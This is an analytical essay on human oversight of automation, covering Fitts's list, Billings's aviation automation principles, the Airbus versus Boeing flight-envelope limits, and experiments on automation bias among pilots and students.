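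Three of the machines' five advantages still hold. Machines respond faster than people and apply force more steadily, and a computer can run many copies of a program at once. In deduction, machines now go far beyond what Fitts and colleagues described in their 1951 report, which was working through the consequences of given assumptions. AI models now also write mathematical proofs, which requires choosing which of many possible routes to try.

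The other two machine advantages, performing routine tasks uniformly and erasing information completely, hold for ordinary software but less well for AI models. A language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a supervisor who checks it once and finds it correct has learned less about its next answer than a supervisor of conventional equipment would. A computer can clear a memory cell, but what a model learns in training is spread across a vast number of internal values and is difficult to remove.

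The changes on the human side of the list matter most to anyone designing human oversight. It is getting harder to justify giving a person the final decision by saying that people are better at the task. Bainbridge expected people to stay involved for other reasons, including that the public would not accept high-risk systems without them, but public demand for human supervisors does not make them better at catching errors.

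### A test with a robot

Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, tested one division of work that follows from the list. Their task imitated blending, in which a worker grinds damage off a surface such as an aircraft fan blade. Participants used a tool on a robot arm to press on a flat screen showing three dark rectangles that represented damage. A force below 5 newtons removed nothing. Above that, the rate of removal rose steadily with force up to 40 newtons, which could clear a fully damaged spot in two seconds. Pressing on an undamaged area created new damage, which Mol and colleagues called overblending.

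Each of 26 people completed five trials under each of four arrangements, which varied whether the person or the robot controlled the tool's position and which of them controlled its force. When the robot controlled both, the participant watched and pressed a button if it went wrong. The researchers made it go wrong at fixed points. According to Mol and colleagues, the list implies that the person should control position, because people are more adaptable, and the robot should control force, because robots are more consistent. In the table, times, overblending and autonomy are medians, and usefulness is a mean rating.

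| Position | Force | Time (seconds) | Overblending (points) | Usefulness (−2 to 2) | Participant's sense of autonomy (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 110.0 | 0 | 0.18 | 20.5 |
| Person | Robot | 112.9 | 21 | 1.04 | 18.5 |
| Robot | Person | 109.3 | 12,368 | −0.01 | 6.5 |
| Robot | Robot | 90.7 | 5,269 | 0.66 | 4.5 |

The recommended split led to far less overblending (p = 0.04) and less frustration than its reverse, in about the same time. It was no faster or more accurate than working entirely by hand, but people found it less tiring and more useful. The supervised robot was the fastest. Mol and colleagues also say it overblended the least, but its median overblending was higher than in both arrangements where the person steered. Its results varied less, and the differences from those two arrangements were not statistically significant. The sessions were short and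 22 of the participants were men, so the study provides little evidence of how people would supervise such a robot through months of shifts.

Mol and colleagues interpret the results as support for Fitts's list. But the robot finished soonest when it controlled both position and force, following a path that the researchers had programmed, so there is little sign that people were better at positioning the tool. The arrangement that went badly had people supply the force while the robot moved the tool along a path they had not chosen. Mol and colleagues suggest that these participants struggled to match their pressure to the robot's movements. If so, the difficulty came from combining the two halves of the job, and the experiment fits the argument of Dekker and Woods at least as well as it fits the list.

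## Billings's principles of human-centred automation

By 1991 highly automated two-pilot airliners had been in service for ten years, and US accident rates had stayed level or fallen. Ground proximity warnings had sharply reduced the number of crews who flew a sound aircraft into the ground. Yet Billings also saw a new class of mishap, which came from the way crews and automation worked together. In some cases a warning device failed after the crew had skipped the check it was meant to back up. In others the automation worked as designed, but in a mode that was unsafe at that moment, or it reached the limit of what it could correct and nobody noticed.

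Forecasters expected passenger numbers to rise 75% by the end of the century. If flights grew as fast and the accident rate stayed the same, the number of accidents would also rise 75% from its 1991 level. The airlines' association had also begun to doubt that the most automation available was always the best, and wanted a philosophy to replace that rule. In a 1976 analysis cited by Gawron (2019) in *Automation in Aviation*, Edwards had already put "unclear philosophies" about the partnership between people and machines first among six problems with cockpit automation. Edwards also thought designers tended to automate whatever they could, whether or not it was desirable.

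Billings proposed human-centred automation, which he defined as "automation designed to work cooperatively with human operators in the pursuit of stated objectives". A fully robotic aircraft does not fit this definition, because nobody has a critical role in it once the designers have finished. He borrowed the engineer William Rouse's remark that the aeroplane is there to support the pilot, whose responsibility is to get people from one place to another, not to fly the aeroplane.

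### From responsibility to intent

Billings's argument starts from the pilot's responsibility for the safety of the flight. The airlines' association assumed that people would continue to manage the aviation system through 2010, and US regulations gave the captain essentially unlimited authority to keep a flight safe. Billings concluded that the pilot must be in command, which assumes that whoever is responsible for the outcome should also have the power to determine it.

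To command, the pilot must be involved, which means taking an active part in the flight, either by steering or by managing the people and machines that do. This assumes that someone who has only been watching cannot take over well, as the 1951 report and Bainbridge had both argued. Billings warned against inventing chores to keep pilots involved, because pilots resent tasks that serve only to show they are present, and find ways around them. One airline took a better approach and gave long-haul crews the tools to keep replanning the flight for economy.

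To be involved, the pilot must be informed. Billings wrote that a pilot's decisions become almost random without information about the flight, but that too much information can be at least as dangerous as too little. The principle therefore depends on whether designers can predict what a pilot will need to know, and when.

The pilot must be able to monitor the automation as well as the aircraft, because the automation can fail too. In 1991, critical systems typically had two or three computers do the same calculation and compare results, and they alerted the crew only if the computers disagreed badly enough to disrupt the function. The crew then had to take over immediately, so Billings wanted them to follow the system's work all along. The automation must also be predictable, because the crew need to know what normal operation looks like to recognise a departure from it. Some failures, however,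 look the same as normal operation. If an autopilot stops working while the aircraft is flying steadily, the pilot may not see or feel any change, so Billings insisted that the system announce such failures.

The automation must monitor the pilot as well, since pilots also make mistakes. A flight management system could flag a west longitude entered between two east longitudes. Another computer could ask for confirmation before a pilot shut off the fuel to both engines in flight, which had happened at least twice. These checks work only if a computer can distinguish an error from an unusual but deliberate action, and Billings recognised that sometimes it can't. For example, it can't tell whether a pilot who does nothing has decided not to act or has forgotten to.

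His last principle addresses that problem. Each element of the system must know the others' intent. For a computer, intent means what it is set to do next and why. Pilots declare their intentions to controllers in a flight plan, and controllers reply with a clearance. In emergencies this exchange tends to break down. One study of incident reports found that in about a third of cases, handling an in-flight emergency led to another problem, most often involving other aircraft. Billings thought that better communication of intent would have prevented some of these problems, though the data could not prove it.

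Billings later extended the principles from pilots to air traffic controllers. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker sets out that version as a premise (controllers bear the responsibility), an axiom (controllers must remain in command) and a series of corollaries. This format makes the argument look more rigorous than it is, because not every corollary follows from the axiom. Given the assumptions above, it does follow that controllers must be involved, informed and able to monitor the automation, and that the automation must be predictable. But the requirement that machines monitor people follows from the fact that people make mistakes, and would hold even if nobody were in command.

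### Classes of automation and degrees of control

Billings sorted automation into three classes by purpose. Control automation moves the aircraft or runs its subsystems, such as fuel and hydraulics. Information automation covers the displays, navigation and communications that give pilots the aircraft's position and condition. He took both terms from Delmar Fadden of Boeing and added management automation, which lets the pilot set goals for the flight and directs the other two classes to carry them out. The flight management system is the main example.

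In its 1998 report, the National Research Council divided automation differently, into gathering and integrating information, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Billings's classes give less detail about how a decision is made, but they show how much influence a machine can have without operating the controls. For instance, the computer that misclassified the fuel leak on the hypothetical ocean flight was a form of information automation.

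He also arranged the pilot's possible roles along a continuum, from high involvement to low:

- **Direct manual control:** the pilot flies without help.
- **Assisted manual control:** the pilot flies with aids such as powered controls and a flight director.
- **Shared control:** computers reshape the pilot's inputs, as in the A320.
- **Management by delegation:** the pilot tells the autopilot to hold a heading, altitude or speed.
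- **Management by consent:** the automation waits for approval before each new phase.
- **Management by exception:** the automation proceeds unless the pilot objects.
- **Autonomous operation:** the system follows its designers' instructions and normally needs no attention from the pilot.

A crew can occupy several of these positions at once, such as by setting thrust by hand while the autopilot steers. Billings wanted pilots to have a reasonable range to choose from, because they differ in skill, experience and tiredness. But each added option costs money and takes training time, and pilots have to practise it to stay familiar with it. He was most worried about the low-involvement end of the range, and suggested management by consent instead of management by exception as one way to keep pilots involved.

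### Attributes that pull against each other

The principles describe what the pilot needs. Billings also listed ten attributes that automation should have. At Fadden's suggestion, he arranged them in pairs, because more of one often means less of the other.

| Attribute | Paired with |
|---|---|
| Accountable: can explain its actions on request | Subordinate: does not take command, except in situations defined in advance |
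| Predictable: behaves as experience leads the pilot to expect | Adaptable: changes with circumstances and offers the pilot options |
| Comprehensible: the pilot can understand it | Flexible: suits different pilots and conditions |
| Dependable: does what the pilot orders, every time | Informative: shows what it is doing and what comes next |
| Error-resistant: makes mistakes hard to commit | Error-tolerant: catches mistakes or limits the harm |

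An incident reported in 1976 shows how making automation adaptable can make it less predictable. The crew of a wide-body aircraft was landing with the autopilot in a mode that let the pilot steer through it by moving the control column, which set a rate of change instead of moving the control surfaces directly. None of the crew noticed that the mode was still on. The nose rose to 14 degrees and the tail struck the runway. Some airlines later gave up this option and had the mode disabled on new aircraft to make the controls more predictable.

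A more sensitive collision warning system misses fewer threats but gives more false alarms, so pilots stop trusting it. Engineers can refine the calculations to remove false alarms, but Billings noted that the added complexity makes the system less dependable.

Some pairs of principles only appear to conflict. Automation that acts only on direct orders takes few actions that need explaining, so accountability matters more as automation becomes less subordinate. Billings said that error resistance and error tolerance complement each other. Where principles do conflict, his one rule was to err on the side of keeping the pilot in the loop.

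In *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996), Billings gave a shorter diagnosis, tracing the incidents to complexity, autonomy, coupling (a change in one part of a system affects others) and opacity (too little feedback). His 1997 book adds that these problems occur in other fast-changing fields. Vakil and Hansman (2000), summarised by Gawron, support the point about complexity. They counted the independent paths through the automation of four Boeing types and found extremely high numbers at transitions between modes. The 93 pilots they surveyed named the same transitions as troublesome. In 2013 a US government and industry working group still listed mode confusion and excessive reliance on automation among the weaknesses of the flight deck. The list is weak evidence against the principles, though, because it does not separate designs that followed them from designs that did not.

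### An automatic repair judged by the principles

The MD-11's automatic response to a failed hydraulic pump is a test case for these principles. The aircraft's computers, called system controllers, reconfigure the equipment and alert the crew. The pilots can then call up a diagram of the system in its new state and review the consequences on a paper checklist. They can also switch the system to manual. Douglas, the manufacturer, did not fully automate any step that would irreversibly reduce the aircraft's ability to complete its flight.

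The captain kept command in the sense that they could undo what the computers did. But the procedures did not encourage this, and a crew that switched to manual lost the automatic protection. The pilots were barely involved by design, because Douglas wanted to lighten their workload, and in an emergency they may well have more urgent tasks than reconfiguring the hydraulics.

The crew is informed only afterwards. They can clear the alert by calling up the diagram, whether or not they understand it. To monitor the automation, they would also need to know that the controllers are working properly, and the state of the hydraulics is only indirect evidence of that. Billings warned that a simple display in front of a complicated system may hide problems that appear in a later emergency. As for predictability, pilots can learn in training how the automation responds to one failed pump, but they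 are much less likely to have seen how it responds to a failed pump followed by a failed generator.

The controllers monitor machinery, so they do little to satisfy the principle that automation should monitor the pilot. The principle about intent requires the crew to know what the computers will do if a second pump fails, and the crew cannot learn that just from knowing what the computers have already done.

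A design based on consent would prepare the same repair and wait for the pilot to approve it. This would better satisfy the principles of involvement and intent, but it would work less well if fluid were draining away while both pilots were busy. The principles help designers see what each design gives up, but not how much delay to accept for a more involved pilot. Billings left that question open until airlines had more experience with the MD-11.

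Manufacturers have since gone further. According to Airbus' *Safety beyond standard* (2023), the A350 was its first aircraft with an autopilot that can compensate for system and sensor failures and remain in control, and the company has been bringing the A320 and A330 up to the same standard since 2020. This spares the crew from having to take over abruptly at a bad moment. It also makes it more important for the displays to show how much has failed, since the aircraft may still be flying smoothly.

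### Final authority at the edge of the envelope

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which it can fly without losing control or damaging its structure. Software can stop the pilot from leaving the envelope, and the two largest manufacturers, Airbus and Boeing, disagree about whether the pilot should be able to overrule it. On the A320 and later Airbus models, the aircraft will not exceed these limits however far the pilot pulls the stick. The protections disappear in a back-up mode, but according to Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus*, the crew cannot select that mode. The same article quotes Boeing's design philosophy, which begins "The pilot is the final authority". According to Airways' *Airbus flight laws*, the controls on the Boeing 777 and later fly-by-wire models resist and warnings sound near the limit, but the pilot can push past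 it in an emergency.

Billings favoured soft limits of this kind, which the MD-11 also had. He advised designers to let pilots exceed normal limits unless there were "truly compelling reasons" not to, and observed that a hard limit puts the designer in ultimate command instead of the pilot. He cited several cases in which pilots had exceeded the legal load limits and nearly all the aircraft had been recovered, though with damage. He also cited a wide-body crew that banked abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. That example is weaker because a hard limit might still have allowed the turn, depending on where the designers set it.

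Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot at the US pilots' union, made the same case more bluntly in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Bubble of Protection* (1999), saying that pulling too hard may damage the aircraft's structure, but hitting a mountain damages it more.

The case for hard limits is that pilots lose control of aircraft more often than they need to exceed the aircraft's limits. According to Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023), loss of control has long been a leading cause of accidents. With a hard limit, a pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once and get the most performance the aircraft can safely deliver. Without one, the pilot has to judge how far to pull while frightened and short of time, and may stall the aircraft. But the software relies on sensors, and if their readings are wrong, it may prevent the pilot from taking the correct action.

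The contrast between Airbus and Boeing is also easy to exaggerate. A reader argued in a letter published by Marginal Revolution as *More on the difference between Airbus and Boeing control systems* (2013) that all jets warn or resist the pilot near the limits. According to the reader, Airbus has slightly more of these systems and sets them to act slightly earlier, and both makers' aircraft automatically reduce thrust if they go too fast.

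Crews who exceeded a limit and survived are evidence that overriding can help, but they have to be weighed against crews who lost control because no hard limit stopped them. Billings conceded that such emergencies are so rare that empirical support for either hard or soft limits is hard to find. His preference for soft limits therefore comes mostly from the principle of command.

### Whether command follows from law or from evidence

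That principle rests partly on Billings's view that nobody can fairly be held responsible for something they do not fully control. Dekker, his research assistant on the later book, recalls him applying this view to Free Flight, a plan to let aircraft fly less regimented routes. Its supporters admitted that controllers would not be able to detect every conflict and would have to rely on automation. Billings objected that the controllers would still be held responsible.

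This is a persuasive ethical argument, but it only shows that responsibility and authority should go together. A government could achieve that by giving the controller more authority, or by moving the responsibility to whoever built or bought the automation. The regulations of 1991 established who was responsible at the time but not who ought to be, and the same is true of any later law that puts a person in charge of an algorithm.

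Billings also made an empirical argument that automation will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, and that a crew in command can recover. Testing this requires knowing how often crews rescue failing automation and how often they override automation that was right. The accident and incident reports he had do not give either rate. Instead, he put the burden of proof on designers. Before the industry considered any arrangement other than crew command, they would have to prove conclusively that their systems had no unforeseen failures, a standard that no designer or pilot could meet.

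Billings also allowed exceptions. He accepted that automation should land the aircraft in very low cloud and poor visibility, when pilots might not see well enough to land safely by hand. The pilots then exercise command by deciding whether to start the approach and when to abandon it. They keep real authority, but they may not be able to take over the landing if the automation fails.

### Human flexibility in 2026

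The empirical argument depends on people having abilities that computers lack. Billings named three: picking signals out of noise, reasoning under uncertainty, and forming abstract concepts. He argued that these gave the aviation system a flexibility "that cannot now, and may never, be attained by computational systems". He was thinking of events such as the 1989 engine failure on a DC-10 at Sioux City, which nobody had planned for. This view was common in the 1990s. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) argued that operators' experience and judgement would be needed because no technology or designer can foresee every possibility. A year later the council added that controllers could clearly outperform automation at problems that demand creativity or knowledge from distant fields.

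Billings's "cannot now" is out of date. His reason was that computers could learn from experience only in narrow, well-understood domains, but AI models now solve problems in many fields without having been programmed to solve them. His "may never" was a forecast, and designing an aircraft around it would be unwise. Still, progress in AI doesn't establish that a computer could have managed the Sioux City emergency in real time and on the first attempt. The A350's autopilot copes with failures its designers prepared for, but Billings set a higher standard.

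Progress on flexibility also makes it harder to satisfy Billings's principle that automation should be predictable, because pilots find it harder to predict a machine that can improvise in an emergency. Billings thought that decision-making systems in the cockpit should probably not adapt at all, because pilots could not monitor them if they did. People are adaptable and unpredictable too, and aviation constrains them with training, standard procedures and regular checks. Similar constraints might work for adaptable software, but pilots would have to be able to trust the checks.

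### Two-way monitoring and the 1951 rule

Fitts and colleagues argued in a 1951 report that machines should monitor people, because people are poor monitors. Billings kept this principle but added that people should also monitor machines. He had good reason, since by 1991 machines were doing most of the flying and somebody had to notice when they failed. But his addition gives people the kind of monitoring work that the 1951 report had tried to spare them.

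Fitts and colleagues favoured equipment that makes it impossible to break a basic safety rule, whereas Billings generally preferred equipment that queries or warns the pilot, because a machine that forbids an action limits the pilot's authority. He was not entirely consistent, and in places he suggested blocking certain hazardous instructions outright.

Billings tried to make human monitoring workable by keeping pilots active, so that they would already be following the flight if something went wrong. In one guideline, he tells designers to assume that pilots will rely on reliable automation, "because they will". He also warns that adding a second alarm to catch the failure of the first can lead to an endless chain of alarms. The principle that pilots must be able to monitor automation is therefore a requirement for designers to meet, by providing clear displays and predictable machines.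 Whether pilots then check the displays often enough depends on their behaviour, and Billings's evidence on that was mainly incident reports and field observations.

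## Experiments on following and failing to check automated advice

Researchers working with NASA planted faults in simulated flights and counted how many pilots noticed them, to measure how often pilots rely on automation that is wrong.

### Which engine to shut down

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) had crews deal with an engine shutdown in a simulator. Some crews used a paper checklist and others used one of two electronic ones. An electronic checklist can sense and display the state of the aircraft, so the crew can read the checklist instead of the instruments. In the simulation, the computer's advice and the instruments pointed to different engines.

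Later writers usually report that 75% of pilots in the study erred with the automated checklist and 25% with the paper one. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give these as the proportions who shut down the engine that was not on fire. Aviation Today gives the same percentages for crews who shut down an engine, but does not say it was the wrong one. The abstract of the 1992 paper gives no percentages. Skitka, who later borrowed the scenario, describes it as a decision about which of two engines was more badly damaged, a harder judgement than telling a burning engine from a sound one. The gap between the two checklists is large on any reading, but 75% may overstate how many pilots made a clear mistake.

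Mosier and colleagues also compared crews using a checklist with crews working from memory. They concluded that memorised steps and checklists that report the aircraft's condition discourage crews from gathering information. If so, part of the problem is having a ready-made answer, whether or not it comes from a computer.

### A fire warning without a fire

The 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, which defined automation bias as a shortcut, tested pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft. According to Aviation Today, they flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The engine-monitoring system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Although the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, virtually all of them shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the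 pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

When they described their decisions, pilots also tended to remember supporting cues that had never been there. These false memories recurred when pilots flew in pairs. A pilot may therefore sincerely but mistakenly report having checked the other indicators, so researchers need a record of what pilots looked at as well as the pilots' own accounts.

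Jovchevski and colleagues cite the 1998 study's finding that more experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. However, the study could not show how many of the same faults the pilots would have missed without automation, because it had no second group doing the same task unaided.

### A hundred events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison with 80 students in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), and Skitka reports the results in more detail. Each student flew eight trials of just over eight minutes on a desktop simulator, using a joystick to keep a moving circle centred and pressing a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. They also watched four gauges, pressing one button if a gauge entered its red zone and another if three did so at once.

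Half of the students had an automated aid, which announced events on the screen and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, it was correct on 88, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong directive on six. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them the gauges and map were always accurate. The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly.

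| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Failed to announce it | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Judging by the statistics, only 64 of the 80 students were included in this comparison. Skitka does not explain why, but the difference is so large that it probably doesn't matter. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and only one followed none. The unaided students had no directives to follow, so their score of about 6 in the third row is what remains of their total.

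One figure in the NASA report is wrong. Skitka says that the aided students were 65% accurate on the unannounced events, but they missed a mean of 2.44 out of six, which is an accuracy of 59%. Aviation Today's account of the 1999 article correctly says that they missed 41% of these events. It also says that students followed 65% of the false prompts, which matches the figure of 3.92 out of six. The NASA report seems to give this commission error rate as the accuracy on the unannounced events.

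The abstract of the 1999 article is also easy to misread. Skitka and colleagues write that students without automation outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect aid. This was true when the aid failed, but over all 100 events the aided students did better by five events.

Although the aid took over much of the monitoring, students who had it kept the circle centred no more accurately than students without it. They also rated the session just as difficult and said they had put in as much effort.

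### How often an aid can fail and still help

These means allow a rough estimate of how reliable such an aid must be. When the aid was right, it raised the proportion of correct responses from 81.6% to 94.4%, a gain of about 12.7 percentage points. On the twelve events where it failed, students with the aid got an average of 5.64 right (47.0%), compared with 11.83 (98.6%) for students without it, a loss of about 51.6 points.

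If *f* is the proportion of events on which the aid fails, its gains and losses cancel out when

12.7 × (1 − *f*) = 51.6 × *f*

which gives *f* = 12.7 ÷ 64.3, or about 20%. In the experiment the aid failed on 12% of events, so it was still worth having.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but following a false fire warning may mean losing an engine, while missing a point on the map means a late radio call. If the errors people make when the aid fails are ten times as harmful as the ones it prevents, the loss becomes 516 points and the break-even failure rate falls to about 2.4%. An aid that is right 97% of the time would then do more harm than good, even though people using it would make fewer errors in total.

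The calculation is only illustrative, because it compares different events. Students without the aid got no messages, yet they handled 98.6% of the twelve failure events correctly and 81.6% of the rest. The twelve must have been easier, or the researchers scored them more leniently. On the unannounced events, the researchers counted any response as noticing, even a wrong one. If the unaided students had also scored 81.6% on the twelve, and the aided students had done no worse than they did, the aid would have broken even at a failure rate of about 27% instead of 20%.

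It also assumes that people behave the same way however often the aid fails. Students would probably notice an aid that was wrong one time in five and start checking it, which would reduce the loss. They would have little reason to check one that failed once in a thousand events, and might miss nearly every failure. If they caught none, the break-even rate with tenfold costs would be about 1.3%. Experiments on complacency test how checking changes as automation becomes more reliable.

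Pilots show a similar pattern of gains and losses. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) describes an experiment in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that identified the icing condition, and nine had one that told them how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the display that gave commands. In terms of the four stages of automation, inaccurate automation did more harm at the decision stage than at the analysis stage.

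### Attempts to make people check

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who flew the same simulator alone or in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors.

Adding a second person could plausibly have reduced errors or increased them, because people often work harder with others present but tend to put in less effort when they share responsibility for a task. In one earlier study, people watching for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people watching alone. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals in how often they missed unannounced events or followed wrong directives, and the published account by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reports the same result.

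Two people checking independently should have done much better. The overall omission rate was about 31%. If each member of a pair independently had that chance of missing an event, both would miss only about 10% of events, or 0.6 out of six. One reason the pairs fell short of this may be that the experimenters gave the co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to stand in for other cockpit duties. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something also had to speak up. The participants were students who had practised for a few minutes, so the result is weak evidence about airline crews who have trained to cross-check each other. NASA ran a parallel study with pairs of professional pilots, and Skitka reports that the bias persisted there, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

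The experimenters also varied the instructions. They told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must. A third group also had to check, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 wrong directives, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the first. Participants trained about the bias made about a third fewer commission errors than the first group, but they still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

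The training did not reduce omission errors. This may be because a wrong directive prompts a trained person to remember the lesson. When the aid fails to announce an event, nothing prompts a check, so the person has to watch constantly.

Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every directive, and it made no difference. Because the word appeared with both correct and incorrect directives, it did not help participants tell which ones to doubt. This evidence suggests that a constant reminder to check automated recommendations has little effect.

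The evidence on whether accountability reduces these errors is mixed. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports two studies, one with students and one with commercial pilots, in which participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But in the 1998 study of glass-cockpit pilots, making pilots accountable had no significant effect, although those who already felt accountable did check more. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, so an airline that demanded accountability from everyone else would not necessarily change how they work.

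### Saving effort or trusting too much

The remedies worth trying depend on why people follow automated advice. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two explanations in the research. One is that people avoid mental effort where they can, and following the computer saves them the work of checking. The other is that they trust the computer more than its performance warrants, so they may believe it even after seeing evidence against it. Easier checks should help people who are saving effort, while those who trust the computer too much need a better idea of when it fails.

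The student study gives some support to each. Students thought that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its directives by a similar amount. They also knew that the gauges were never wrong. So they often followed the aid even though they considered the gauges more accurate, which is hard to explain by excessive trust in the aid's accuracy.

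Students who felt that the automated aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match). The more often students thought the aid gave wrong directives, the fewer of them they followed (−0.44). Skitka interprets the second correlation the opposite way, writing that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. This seems to be a mistake, since the students were asked how often the aid failed.

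Skitka then gave 70 students a written scenario that included the instrument readings, so they did not have to check the instruments themselves. The students imagined flying a twin-engined airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. The students made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. Each time, Skitka told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and whether the nearest airport was close or far.

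Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students had no overall preference for the computer. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it. But individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which suggests that some students leaned towards gauges and others towards computers. Similar scenarios about a car (69 students) and a nuclear power station (61 students) gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

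Those two scenarios also showed a different bias, towards action. In each, one source reported a problem that called for action while the other indicated that all was well, and students tended to follow the source reporting the problem. In the power station, for example, the average was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The tendency was stronger when students knew that failing to act could release radioactivity. In the car, it disappeared when stopping meant getting out in a dangerous neighbourhood.

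When the aid in the flight simulator was wrong, it directed students to press a button, while the gauges generally indicated that they should do nothing or something else. Some of the commission errors in the earlier results may therefore reflect a preference for acting when in doubt. The same could be true of pilots who shut down an engine after a fire warning.

Students gave the gauges fair weight when they had both readings in front of them, so Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look at the other evidence. But the scenarios only show that people don't automatically discount gauges. The students had no time pressure and no other tasks, and they could read the reliability of each source off the page. To learn what people do in a busier setting, researchers have to record what those people look at.

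### Looking without taking it in

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Engineering students had to find and repair faults while an automated aid proposed diagnoses. Tank levels, flow rates and other readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, which let the computer record every check.

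In the first experiment, 18 students accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis, although 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The other seven had left out part of the necessary check. Students who detected the error spent more time than usual on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid. Those who missed it spent no more time than when the aid was right.

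The second experiment tested whether these students had seen the contradiction and dismissed it. Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each of 88 students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it, six of them without checking everything. Of the five who had checked everything, four could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The fifth knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, without giving a clear reason.

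Manzey and colleagues call this looking without seeing. Some students may instead have taken in the low flow but then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had accepted, much as pilots remembered signs of a fire that never happened. The time spent on each reading in the first experiment suggests inattention, but five people are too few to be sure.

Half of the 88 students had already seen the aid fail once, at the start of the session. Two of these 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%). After about 20 correct diagnoses, the students who had seen the early failure had largely regained their trust in the aid, but they still opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify it, compared with 92.0% in the other group. Letting trainees experience a failure therefore looks more effective than ordering them to verify, though the two have only been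 tried on different tasks.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues define two forms of automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows the computer, or takes the lack of an alert as reassurance, without consulting accessible evidence to the contrary. In strong automation bias, the person is aware of that evidence and follows the computer anyway. On the hypothetical ocean flight, never adding up the fuel gauges would be the weak form, and adding them up but still believing the message would be the strong form.

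"Accessible" here means a competent person in that job could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. A pilot with too much work to check the gauges is therefore not biased in this sense, and the fault may lie with whoever designed the job. Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias in high-stakes work as a form of negligence. They consider strong bias a different moral failure, in which a person gives up their judgement to a machine.

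Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust in a system is excessive depends on what the system can actually do, regardless of how confident the user is. They are replying to the objection that people who are unsure of their own judgement may have good reason to follow a computer they know is usually right. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant is creditworthy but isn't confident. A scoring system rates the applicant high-risk, and the officer knows that its data included few people with irregular incomes like the applicant's. If the officer defers because the system is generally accurate, they ignore a specific reason to doubt it in this case.

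That example works because the officer knows about the flaw. Jovchevski and colleagues are less convincing when they call trust excessive because following the computer led to a wrong decision, as with pathologists who replaced a correct estimate with an AI's wrong one. If a computer is right 94% of the time and a person is right 80% of the time, a person who defers to the computer will sometimes abandon a correct answer for a wrong one, but deferring may still be the better policy. The student simulator avoided this difficulty because its gauges were always right and the students knew it, although gauges in a real aircraft can also fail.

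Some evidence supports the strong form. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which people decided whether to cooperate with another player after seeing that player's past choices. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Manzey and colleagues also attribute most of the harm in the icing study to pilots who followed the aid despite contrary cues they could feel in the aircraft's motion. Pilots don't have to look those cues up, so saving effort is a less natural explanation, although a busy pilot could miss them.

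In the life-support experiment, however, the strong form was rare, and only one of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis clearly showed it. The four who opened all the readings but could not report them correctly don't fit either definition well, because they consulted the evidence but apparently weren't aware of what it meant. They would have looked diligent in a log of their clicks. Requiring them to open the readings would not have helped, but asking them to state a value before accepting the diagnosis might have.

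### From students to airline crews

The student experiments are good evidence that an aid can cause people to miss events. Students with and without the aid faced the same events, and those with it made more than ten times as many omission errors. The studies with pilots are less complete, but they also suggest that an aid can have this effect.

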